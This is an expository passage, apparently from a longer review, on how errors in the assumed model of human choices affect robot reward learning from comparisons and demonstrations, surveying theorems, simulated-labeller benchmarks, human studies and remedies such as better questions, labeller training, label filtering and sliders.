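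The choice of pairs also affects how fast a program learns when the model is right. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure, connectivity, that is high when the compared pairs reveal differences across all the options on which the reward will be tested. In their artificial data, low connectivity went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Comparing clips of a robot only within each stage of a task would give little information about how to trade one stage against another.

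### Small errors in a model of demonstrations

The most general theorems about misspecification concern learning from demonstrations, where a program infers the reward from a person's own actions. The usual assumption is again that the person follows the Boltzmann model, but here the person chooses among all possible actions instead of between two videos.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that a nearly correct model of people does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward weights is more than half the largest possible.

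In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Some people like high numbers and others like low ones. The program observes a single choice, 1, and infers that the person likes high numbers. But the person may like low numbers and also hugely overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that overvaluing it barely changes the person's overall behaviour, but it makes 1 their most likely choice.

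Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the quirk has to occur exactly where the program happened to check. A choice between two videos also has no narrow interval where a quirk could go unnoticed, so the construction doesn't apply directly to comparisons.

Their second theorem is more encouraging. It says that the expected squared error in the reward weights is at most

(2/c) × the model's error

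where the model's error is the relative entropy between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, averaged over the situations the person actually reaches. If the model's error halves, so does this limit.

The theorem assumes that a single set of weights fits the demonstrations best. It also assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the weights, with c measuring how strongly it curves. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a weight rises must not become more likely again as the weight rises further. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample to this second assumption on a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move if the weight is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

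They also show that the model's error grows at most linearly with two common biases, false beliefs about how the world works and short-sightedness. However, these bounds can be far too loose to be useful. In one of their grid tasks, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound for false beliefs allows a model error 75,000 times the error in the beliefs.

### Experiments with simulated and human demonstrators

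Hong and colleagues then measured how the two errors are related in practice. On three small grids, a simulated demonstrator could walk to a distant goal with a reward of 3 or stop at a nearer square with a reward of 1. Lava squares trapped any demonstrator that stepped on them, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. The program was given everything except the reward for the goal. The error in its estimate of that reward rose with the model's error, but less than proportionally.

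The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's position from how a simulated player flew. Some of these players underestimated the thrust they needed, and others had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a simplified version of the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers treated the imitation as the true human behaviour, then moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the imitation by mixing the two in different proportions. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to the imitation.

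This is evidence that small modelling errors need not be disastrous, but the test was easy. The program had to learn only one number in each task, and the imitation averaged ten people into a single player. The models also improved along a straight path towards the right answer, whereas a researcher who corrects one bias may leave another in place or make it worse.

### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

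Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume unlimited demonstrations and ask exactly how a person may depart from the assumed model before the program learns a reward with the wrong consequences. The answer depends on which consequences need to be correct.

If the learned reward only needs to have the same best behaviour as the true one, the Boltzmann model works as long as people take every action at least occasionally and take the best actions in each situation most often. The other probabilities can have any pattern. If the reward must also rank all possible behaviours correctly, the model can be wrong only about the noise level. The same is true of comparisons, where the most frequent choice gives the best option and the exact frequencies determine the rest.

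Assuming that people act perfectly is much riskier. Skalse and Abate prove that a program based on this assumption tolerates no error in it, so there is good reason to allow for some noise in people's choices, even if the logistic curve is wrong.

The Boltzmann model is not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what actions lead to. In 2022 Skalse and Abate supposed that a small mistake in either would lead to a similar reward, but they later proved that this is not guaranteed. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank behaviours, on a scale from 0 to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the learned and true reward functions can reach at least 0.5, at which point they are almost unrelated.

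Some changes to a reward cancel out over time. For example, a program can add a bonus when the robot arrives in a state and a penalty that cancels it, after discounting, when the robot leaves. With the right discount factor, even a very large bonus has no effect on behaviour, so demonstrations can't rule it out. If the factor is 0.98 instead of 0.99, one per cent of the bonus is left over. For a bonus of 1,000, that is 10, which may be larger than all the rewards that matter.

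They also prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to small changes in people's behaviour. People who barely care about a task act almost at random, whether they slightly like or slightly dislike the outcome. A tiny change in how they act can therefore make the program learn the opposite of what they want.

### Why the theorems disagree

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the distance between two sets of weights. That distance can be large even if both sets rank all behaviours identically, for example if one is ten times the other. It can also be tiny when the two rankings are opposite, as with the weights 0.01 and −0.01. They add that a single best-fitting reward rarely exists in practice, and that nobody has established how often strong concavity holds.

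These objections to the theorem are serious, but the pessimistic results also have limits, because they concern the worst case over all possible reward functions. Someone who slightly likes an outcome and someone who slightly dislikes it count as maximally far apart, even though a mistake about either person's preference would matter little to that person. The huge bonuses are also possible only if the program allows them. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of rewards could remove some of these cases, if the true reward stays in the set. A linear reward with five sensible features allows far fewer of these cases than a neural network does.

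Neither group of researchers analyses comparisons, but Hong and colleagues' argument carries over to a single pair if the program has unlimited answers. In that case, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the range of reward differences that the program considers, where p is the logistic probability. In the example with random answers, the program learned 2.65 for a true difference of 4, a squared error of 1.8, although the model's error was only 0.039. The theorem limits the squared error to 4.4 if differences of up to 4 are possible, and to 32 if differences of up to 6 are possible. The guarantee gets weaker as the pairs get easier, because large changes in the reward difference then barely change the labeller's behaviour. A labeller who is right 99% of the time is hard to tell apart from one who is right 99.9% of the time, but the logistic model with β = 1 gives them reward differences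 of 4.6 and 6.9.

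## How much worse do robots behave as a result?

An error in the learned reward does harm only if it changes what the robot does. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) inferred a reward for a simulated car that had to merge between two others. In one case the learned weights matched the true ones poorly, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. A car that used the learned weights still earned 86% of the best possible return, on a scale where driving straight ahead at constant speed earns 0. The search for the weights had started from the true ones, which may have helped. Researchers therefore have to measure the harm by letting a robot act on the learned reward and scoring its behaviour.

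### Six simulated labellers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, did this with simulated labellers that each have a different fault. Every labeller follows the same procedure.

1. It adds up the true rewards in each segment. If even the better total is below a threshold, it skips the question.
2. If the two totals differ by less than another threshold, it answers "equal", which counts as half a vote for each segment.
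3. Otherwise it draws an answer from the logistic model. It can discount earlier steps, multiplying a reward that came k steps before the end by γᵏ.
4. It reverses the answer with probability ε.

| Labeller | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the higher total | β infinite |
| Noisy | Follows the logistic model | β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Reverses one answer in ten | ε = 0.1 |
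| Short-sighted | Gives later steps more weight | γ = 0.9 |
| Skipping | Refuses to choose between two poor segments | Threshold at a tenth of the robot's average |
| Indifferent | Answers "equal" when the totals are close | Threshold at a tenth of the robot's average |

Each labeller has one fault and is otherwise perfect. The short-sighted one gives 65% of the weight to the last ten steps of a 50-step segment. The thresholds rise as the robot improves. For example, if the robot currently earns 0.8 per step, the threshold for a 50-step segment is 4.

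Lee and colleagues trained a two-legged and a four-legged robot to walk, and a robot arm to press a button and to sweep an object into a hole. The walking robots learned from up to 2,000 comparisons and the arm from 10,000 or 20,000. One learning program was an updated version of the method by Christiano and colleagues. The other, PEBBLE, has the robot explore before collecting any comparisons, and recalculates the rewards of past experience whenever the reward function changes.

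Both programs did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and indifferent labellers, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. PEBBLE did better in most tasks, especially with the arm. In their review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) conclude from these results that both methods perform well only if the labeller makes no errors. Lee and colleagues also tried having the program treat each choice as 95% to 5% instead of certain, but this helped the walking robot only marginally with the mistaken labeller. Since these 2021 results, researchers have developed training methods intended to withstand wrong answers.

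The four-legged robot walked better with the skipping and indifferent labellers than with the perfect one. A likely reason is that the perfect labeller picks a winner even when two segments are almost equally good, and the program counts that choice as evidence of a real difference. An "equal" answer shows that the rewards are close, and errorless choices contain no such information about magnitude.

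The robots did worse with the noisy labeller because its answers were less reliable, not because the choice model was wrong. The noisy labeller follows the formula the programs fit, while the perfect labeller, who never errs, does not. The mistaken labeller does violate the model, but having one answer in ten reversed would also hurt a program that knew about the reversals.

The amount of noise also varies between tasks, because Lee and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to each task's reward scale but kept β = 1 throughout.

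### A biased person treated as a noisy one

To measure how much a wrong model of a person matters, researchers need to give the same behaviour to two programs, one with the right model and one with the wrong model. Chan and colleagues did this with demonstrations by simulated people. They simulated eight departures from perfect planning, including random noise, short-sightedness, optimism, an exaggerated sense of control and a tendency to weigh losses more than gains.

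Most of their tests used 20 artificial worlds with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards, which made 64 possible reward functions. The program used up to 30 observed steps to update the probability of each function. The loss was the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true function. This loss starts at 4.16 if all 64 functions are initially equally likely.

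When the program had the right model, it often learned more from biased people than from perfect planners. This happened with seven of the eight departures, at one or more strengths. It also happened in the merging task, where the program had to infer which of four weights a driver put on keeping up speed. The table converts the losses into typical probabilities.

| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Loss | Typical probability of the true weight |
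|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.38 | 25% |

The drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much weight they put on speed, so the program could only guess that weight. Among the drivers who planned fewer steps ahead, those who put a lot of weight on speed left the road to overtake, so the program could identify them.

The program did far worse when it assumed that a biased person was a Boltzmann planner with β = 10. In both the small worlds and the driving task, the damage from this assumption was much larger than the differences between correctly modelled biases. With this assumption, the program would sometimes have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its initial probabilities.

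In one example, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A program that assumes a Boltzmann planner infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one. More data can make such an error worse. Suppose two candidate rewards start with equal probabilities, and the wrong model gives each observed action a probability of 0.4 under the true reward and 0.6 under the false one. After ten such actions, the probability of the true reward has fallen from 50% to under 2%.

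The model of the person didn't have to be exact. In many cases, a program given the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that modeled the person's errors as Boltzmann noise. A program that modeled the wrong kind of short-sightedness also did better.

The main measure here is what the program inferred, not how a robot then behaved, and all the people were simulated. The results also depend on the person acting over many steps. When comparing two segments, a short-sighted labeller gives a misleading answer only if one segment ends better but the other is better overall, so the damage could be smaller.

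### Options the person never considered

A robot can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

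The robot can even learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose someone who dislikes lava knows only two routes, which cross 5 and 6 squares of it, and takes the route with 5. The robot doesn't know about the route with 6 squares but thinks the person could also have taken routes with 1 or 2 squares. It considers two possible rewards, −1 or +1 for each square of lava, and uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

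| Routes the robot thinks the person considered | Probability that the person dislikes lava |
|---|---|
| 5 and 6 squares (correct) | 73% |
| 1, 2 and 5 squares | 1.4% |

The person's choice was the better of their two routes, but it is the worst of the three on the robot's list.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on four grids with lava. The simulated person always demonstrated the best route they had considered. The researchers measured regret as the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot given the person's real options. The table covers three types of error, with 24 simulated cases of each.

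| Did the person consider the best route? | Robot's list of options | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Omits some real options and adds false ones | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| No | Includes all real options and adds false ones | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| No | Omits some real options and adds false ones | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so these errors often made no difference to the robot's behaviour. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases and has a standard error of about 1.3. Assuming too many options was usually safer than assuming too few, because a longer list is less likely to make the person's actual choice look like the worst one.

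Comparisons largely avoid this problem, since the program records which two videos it showed. Something similar could still happen if the camera angle hides how close the arm comes to the laptop, because the program would treat the labeller's answer as a judgement about a distance they couldn't see.

### Labellers who obey the model

Simulated labellers answer instantly, and because researchers know the labellers' true reward, they can measure exactly how far a robot falls short. Chan and colleagues add that nobody can tell a person to have one particular bias and no others. But the noisy labeller in B-Pref adds up the true rewards and uses a sigmoid to choose its answer. This is exactly the choice model built into the learning program, so a robot's learning to walk from those answers isn't evidence that people choose this way.

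The other labellers in B-Pref violate only some of the model's assumptions. All six score a segment by the rewards inside it and ignore where it is leading, which people in the delivery study took into account. None simulates a person who finds trade-offs harder than other pairs, gets tired, or misreads the task and repeats the same error all session. Lee and colleagues did not fit the settings to human answers, and they acknowledge that each fault alone may not match real behaviour.

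Researchers still rely on these labellers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users who put different weights on three features of a trajectory, so they can disagree, which improves on a single labeller. To make them more like real people, it uses the B-Pref scheme to alter 16% or 28% of their answers. With β = 1, the logistic model predicts these error rates for reward differences of about 1.7 and 0.9. A method that works at both rates is robust to that kind of noise, but the rates were not measured from people.

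In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, a person compared the videos for the experiments on a real arm. *VLP* (2025) replaces the person with a model that judges how well a video follows a written instruction. It compares this model's answers with scripted ones, which a program computes from the true reward. With 100 answers per task, robots did about as well with either kind, and sometimes better with the model's. This result is useful for assessing the model, but the comparison includes no human preferences.

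Scripted labels can also change which method looks best. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) tested several methods on human and scripted labels. Its own method and one version of the weighted-sum model by Kim and colleagues each did about as well with scripted labels as with human ones. Another version, with the same reward model but a different training program, did much worse with scripted labels. The paper concludes that researchers should not treat the two as interchangeable.

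### What happens when people answer

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) contains the broadest comparison of human and scripted answers. About 100 paid workers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning compared segments from simulated robots, video games and driving. They read a description of each task and its standards, and saw five examples that the researchers had explained.

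In a test on a left turn in traffic, the workers agreed more with experts when they had seen the examples. Agreement reached 98% when the researchers also checked answers against a small set by experts and discarded those that fell below an accuracy threshold. Because that figure measures agreement between people who had the same instructions, after filtering, it is weak evidence of how often unfiltered labellers err. It also doesn't measure agreement with scripted labels, which people often disagreed with in the study by Kim and colleagues.

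The robots then learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, using a reward fitted to either the workers' or the scripted answers. The table gives average scores, where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. IQL, CQL and TD3BC are standard training programs. The table leaves out combinations in which robots scored below 20 even with the benchmark's own reward.

| Tasks and training program | Benchmark's own reward | Usual sum, scripted | Usual sum, people | Weighted sum, scripted | Weighted sum, people |
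|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping, IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Running and hopping, CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| Running and hopping, TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Ant in a maze, IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Ant in a maze, CQL | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |

In four of the twelve comparisons between people and scripts, the robots did better with people's answers. In seven others they did worse, by at most about 4 points. People's answers did this well even though scripts should have an advantage, because they are computed from the same benchmark reward that determines the scores. In the remaining comparison, running and hopping with TD3BC, the usual sum scored 23 points lower with people's answers.

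The training program often affected the robots' scores more than who had answered. With the same scripted answers and the usual sum, switching from IQL to CQL lowered the running and hopping score from 73.7 to 50.9. A robot's bad performance is therefore only weak evidence that the model describes people poorly.

These results also make the case for the weighted sum less clear. Much of its advantage in the hopping and walking tests by Kim and colleagues came from one data set, on which it scored 84.5. When Yuan and colleagues tested the same task with the same training program but different labellers, the usual sum scored 87.1 and the weighted sum scored 22.7. On the four mazes that both groups used, the usual sum averaged 20.2 in the earlier study and 51.7 in the later one. Differences this large between studies suggest that a few runs on a few data sets can't settle which model describes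 people better.

People's answers worked especially well in games and driving. Programs scored higher with people's answers than with scripted ones in all five Atari games that Yuan and colleagues tested, using 2,000 comparisons per game. The gap was large in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Qbert (11,302 against 8,171), but smaller than the variation between runs in the other three.

For driving, the researchers had written a reward with eight parts, including penalties for collisions and lane changes. The table gives the share of successful drives.

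| Task | Written reward | Scripted answers | People's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Other cars cutting in | 85% | 81% | 80% |

In one left turn, the car trained on the written reward failed to brake and hit the vehicle in front, while the car trained on people's answers waited. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people judge a clip as a whole and notice things that a simple sum of rewards misses. If so, the workers were not following the usual model, but a program that assumed they were still learned a reward that worked.

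That supports the view that the logistic model is good enough for training robots. It doesn't show that the model is accurate, because every reward in these tests came from the same sigmoid, and another curve might have done better. Learning from recordings also makes robots less sensitive to errors in the reward. Yuan and colleagues left out the expert recordings of Atari games because a program can do well on them by imitation alone. But their robot hand tasks include expert recordings, and most IQL scores on those tasks were above 100 regardless of who had answered.

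### Physical robots

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested a Sawyer robot arm that learned to lift a banana and open a drawer. For each task, the researchers recorded 50 attempts under keyboard control, half of them successful. A person compared 5 pairs of clips for the banana and 10 for the drawer. The program then predicted the answers for 2,000 and 3,000 more pairs, and the arm succeeded more often with these predictions than with the person's answers alone.

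Such results show that a few human answers can be enough for a simple task, but they hardly test the choice model. If half the recordings are failures and researchers pair them at random, about half the pairs will compare a success with a failure. For those pairs, any curve that rises with the reward difference predicts that people will tend to choose the success. The success rates also come from only 10 attempts, so one attempt changes them by 10 percentage points.

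A better test would train the same arm twice on the same human answers, once with the logistic model and once with a rival model. If one version succeeded 80% of the time and the other 70%, about 150 attempts with each would be needed to separate them by two standard errors.

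## What can reduce the mismatch?

A robotics team can try to reduce the mismatch between its labellers' answers and its choice model by asking different questions, changing what it tells labellers to judge, or changing the model and the kind of answer it collects. The first needs no extra effort from labellers, the second takes up their time, and the third replaces some of the old assumptions with new ones.

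### Questions that people can answer

The method that Sadigh and colleagues used to choose questions is called volume removal. Every candidate reward function predicts how likely the person is to answer "A". If p is the average of these predictions, a question's score is

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

The score is highest, at 0.5, when p is one half. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice achieves this maximum. Every candidate then gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves the probability of every candidate. The total probability falls by half, which gives the maximum score, but rescaling restores each candidate's original probability, so the program learns nothing from the answer.

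Their alternative, information gain, measures uncertainty in bits with the entropy h(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for a coin flip and 0 for a certain answer. The score is

h(average of the predictions) − average of h(each prediction)

The first term is high when the program can't predict the person's answer. The second is high when the answer would be hard to predict even given the person's reward, because the person is unsure. The table shows both scores when the program gives equal probability to the cautious person, with weights (1, 3), and the hurried person, with weights (2, 1).

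| Question | Cautious person picks B | Hurried person picks B | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are identical | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A is 10 cm/s faster and passes 10 cm closer | 88% | 27% | 0.49 | 0.30 bits |
| A is 32 cm/s faster and passes 24 cm closer | 98% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.87 bits |

Volume removal gives the useless question as high a score as the best one. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the method still works in practice because the search usually stops at another pair with a good score.

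Fifteen people tested the two methods on a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and 12 people tested them on a Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. For each task, they then answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). With information gain, they also reported fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, significantly so for both simulated robots. Participants in the two simulated tasks then compared a trajectory optimised for each learned reward, and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

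This is good evidence that volume removal selects needlessly hard questions. The study did not include randomly chosen questions, though, and in simulations information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing questions at random did.

The method also relies on the choice model whose mismatch it is meant to reduce, in which only the reward difference matters. If two people both like speed and distance, they can disagree about a pair only if one trajectory is faster and the other stays farther away. The questions that best separate them therefore always involve a trade-off, and Shubatt and Yang found that trade-offs cause errors. Under the ratio curve used earlier to illustrate their model, the cautious person would answer the last question in the table correctly 78% of the time instead of 98%, and the question's information gain would fall from 0.87 to 0.27 bits.

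A program can subtract a penalty from each question's score and stop asking when no question's score exceeds its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues tried a penalty that favours pairs in which one feature differs much more than the others, which may be easier to judge, but they tested it only with simulated people. However, pairs that differ in a single feature produced the wrong ratio of weights in the earlier example with random answers, so easier questions can make a wrong curve more harmful.

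### Teaching people to follow the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed how people answer. They ran five experiments, mostly on the delivery map, in which all participants learned the same rewards. They randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group steered towards a particular rule, such as partial return or regret. The table gives the share of answers that match the rule when it is applied without noise.

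| What the researchers changed | Target rule | People, steered and control | Match, control | Match, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed the quantity | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained people | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then changed the task | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
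| Trained people, then changed the task | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Reworded the question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 and 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Reworded the question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 and 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In the first experiment, participants saw each segment's partial return or regret beside the picture. Nobody told them to use it, but their answers shifted strongly towards agreeing with it (p < 0.01 for both rules). A real program couldn't display these numbers, because calculating them requires the reward it is trying to learn.

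The second experiment trained participants, which a real project could do. One group learned to calculate the "score so far" (partial return), and the other learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score" (partial return plus the value of the last state). Because both segments in a pair started in the same place, ranking them by biggest possible final score is the same as ranking them by regret. Participants practised on three sets of six pairs, with feedback on the last two sets, and were also told how not to choose. They then judged 50 pairs on a different map without feedback. Both groups moved towards the rule they had learned (p < 0.01). But the researchers had also changed the final question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one that asked directly for the higher score, so the effects of training and wording can't be separated.

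The third experiment tested whether the training carries over to another task. After the same lessons, participants learned a task with new rewards, in which a spaceship has to reach Earth, and compared the spaceship's paths. Training for partial return still worked, but training for regret made no difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret in a second task was too tiring. The regret group found it harder to stay focused (2.4 against 1.2 on a scale where 7 is very difficult) and felt less able to work out the score (4.6 against 6.0 out of 7). Regret training also had less room to change choices, since the control group's choices already matched regret on 73% of pairs.

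The last two experiments changed only the question. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return (p < 0.05), while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect. The researchers then added the random tunnels described earlier, which separate regret from the change in expected return. Neither new wording moved answers significantly towards its target. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour the change in expected return, but it made the answers fit the regret model significantly better. A wording that seems natural to researchers may therefore change people's answers in unintended ways, so it needs to be tested in a pilot study.

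The results of the smaller experiments are less certain than their p-values suggest, because the tests compare individual answers and each person gave about 50. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the value used earlier, 500 answers from ten people give about as much information as 85 independent ones. The researchers also excluded many participants who misunderstood the task, including 33 of 60 in the first rewording experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

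Training also takes time. Untrained participants finished in about half the time, so a team could instead hire about twice as many of them for the same money.

### Better measurement or obedience?

Trained participants may have said what the researchers had told them to say. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, the partial return group averaged 4.2 out of 7 and the regret group averaged 6.3. Many people in the partial return group evidently followed a rule that they agreed with only some of the time.

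That isn't necessarily a problem for learning the reward. Someone can correctly report which of two clips has the higher score so far, even if they would rather see the robot do what it does in the other clip. If the program treats the answer as a report about the score, it can recover the reward and work out the best behaviour itself. Problems arise if the program treats the answer as an overall preference. In the example of the car and the brick wall, a person trained on partial return should choose the clip that ends just before the crash. A program that assumes regret would wrongly infer that the person prefers driving towards the wall.

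Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they changed how people express their reward and not the reward itself. In the display and training experiments on the delivery map, each steered group's answers fitted its own rule best. Better knowledge of the map can't explain this, because it should have made people's answers fit both rules better.

They also learned rewards from the answers and checked how often those rewards led to near-optimal driving. By visual comparison, without a statistical test, the steered group did better than the control group in eight of the ten comparisons. In one exception, people trained to judge by partial return followed the rule, but the rewards learned from their answers led to poor driving. The randomly chosen segments included too few pairs in which one segment ended early, the same problem as in the first batch of the delivery study. Adding 50 such pairs,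 with answers computed from the true reward, improved the result.

Two of the eight improvements are hard to explain. People trained for regret before the spaceship task and people asked about better decision-making gave answers that matched regret no better than the control group's, but the rewards learned from those answers were better. Either the answers improved in some other way or the groups were too small for reliable comparisons.

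It's unclear how well training would work when people judge by their own standards. The participants had learned a value for every event, so they could add up a score. Someone watching a robot fold shorts has no such values to add, and may not be able to separate how good the clip is from how promising its ending looks. A fair test would train people on a task with known rewards, let them judge a real robot by their own standards, and then ask whether they like the behaviour the robot learns.

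Even perfect training would fix only the mismatch in what people add up. It wouldn't make their error rate follow a sigmoid or give everyone the same noise level.

### Discarding suspicious answers

A program can also try to detect wrong answers after collecting them. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compare each answer with the reward network's prediction during training. They assume that the network learns the general pattern before it fits individual mistakes, so an answer with a high loss is probably wrong.

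The cut-off comes from a short calculation. If every correct answer has a loss of at most ρ, the network gives every correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ). The opposite answer then has a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ), and its loss is at least

−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln(ρ) + ρ/2

With ρ = 0.1, wrong answers have a loss of at least 2.35, which leaves a wide gap between the losses of right and wrong answers. But if two trajectories are almost equally good, either answer has a loss near 0.69, and no cut-off can separate right answers from wrong ones.

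The program by Cheng and colleagues ignores answers to which its network gives too low a probability. The cut-off is looser early in training, because the robot's new behaviour can make correct answers look unlikely. If the network gives an answer a probability below 1 in 1,000, the program instead learns from the opposite answer. To give the network a better start, Cheng and colleagues first train it to predict how unfamiliar each situation is, the signal the robot uses to explore before anyone answers questions.

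This method goes further than a lapse term, which gives surprising answers little weight but never reverses them. In simulations where 30% of answers were reversed, a robot arm pressed a button 80% of the time with this method and 22% with PEBBLE, the program it builds on. For hammering, the rates were 59% and 9%. These tests used 20,000 and 80,000 simulated answers, far more than any study with people described so far. A simpler method that ignores a fixed share of the most surprising answers reached 74% for the button and 38% for hammering, so most of the improvement for the button came from ignoring answers rather than reversing them.

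The only human evidence comes from one small test, in which five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a simulated hopping robot, knowing only that it should do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written. With 100 of these answers, the new method trained the robot to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. In tests with simulated answers, though, the method performed much worse as the share of reversed answers rose to 30%. Its success with the students' answers therefore suggests that many of their disagreements with the experts' reward function were reasonable rather than random mistakes.

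Filtering assumes that the network's early predictions are mostly right and that answers that contradict them are wrong. If most labellers share a misunderstanding, the network will learn it and the filter will discard the minority's correct answers. Filtering can also distort the reward when the logistic model is true. On a pair whose rewards differ by 3, the model predicts 5% errors, and these errors keep the learned difference near 3. If a filter removes them, the remaining answers are unanimous and the learned difference can grow far beyond 3. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that simulated noise may differ from human noise and that noisier answers require more comparisons.

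### Asking how much better

Wilde and colleagues use their slider to ask people directly for the size of a reward difference, instead of inferring it from their errors. Suppose that the largest reward difference between any two of the robot's trajectories is 8 for the cautious person, and that this person uses the whole slider. On the cup question, where the difference is 2, they should move it a quarter of the way towards B. We can then infer that the gap between the weights on distance and speed is a quarter of the largest reward difference. This leaves far fewer possible rewards than an ordinary choice, which shows only that distance has more weight than speed.

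Rewards learned from the slider did better than those learned with an "About Equal" option in the prediction test described earlier, but that test used only slider questions. Wilde and colleagues therefore repeated the test for the first study with three slider questions and three that had the "About Equal" option, and the slider still did better (p < 0.05).

People did not clearly prefer the behaviour learned from the slider. When the questions were random, they rated the best trajectory under the learned reward 3.6 out of 5 with the slider and 3.9 with three-way answers. When the program selected the questions, the ratings were 4.5 and 4.2. Neither difference was significant. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good trajectory in this task. Participants found the slider no more expressive than three-way answers and harder to use. They rated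 its ease of use 3.8 against 4.5 in one study and 3.6 against 4.6 in the other.

The slider removes the need to infer the size of reward differences from error rates, but using it requires assuming that people place it in proportion to the reward difference and that a given position always means the same thing. Placing it consistently is difficult at the start of a session, when a labeller hasn't yet seen how good or bad the videos can be. With the large amount of noise that Wilde and colleagues assumed, the cautious person in the cup example would put the slider on the wrong side about 20% of the time, whereas under the logistic model with β = 1 they would choose wrongly 12% of the time.

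### Using the time people take

Answering times could help estimate how large the difference between two options is, without an extra question. In the drift-diffusion model, a person collects evidence until one option is far enough ahead, so larger differences lead to faster answers. The table uses the earlier example of a labeller who takes separate glimpses and answers when one video is ahead by five glimpses.

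| Glimpses that favour B | Labeller chooses B | Average number of glimpses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 60% | 88% | 19 |
| 70% | 98.6% | 12 |
| 80% | 99.9% | 8 |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 6 |

The choices in the last two rows are almost impossible to tell apart, but the times still differ by about a quarter. Times are therefore most useful on easy pairs, where people rarely make errors.

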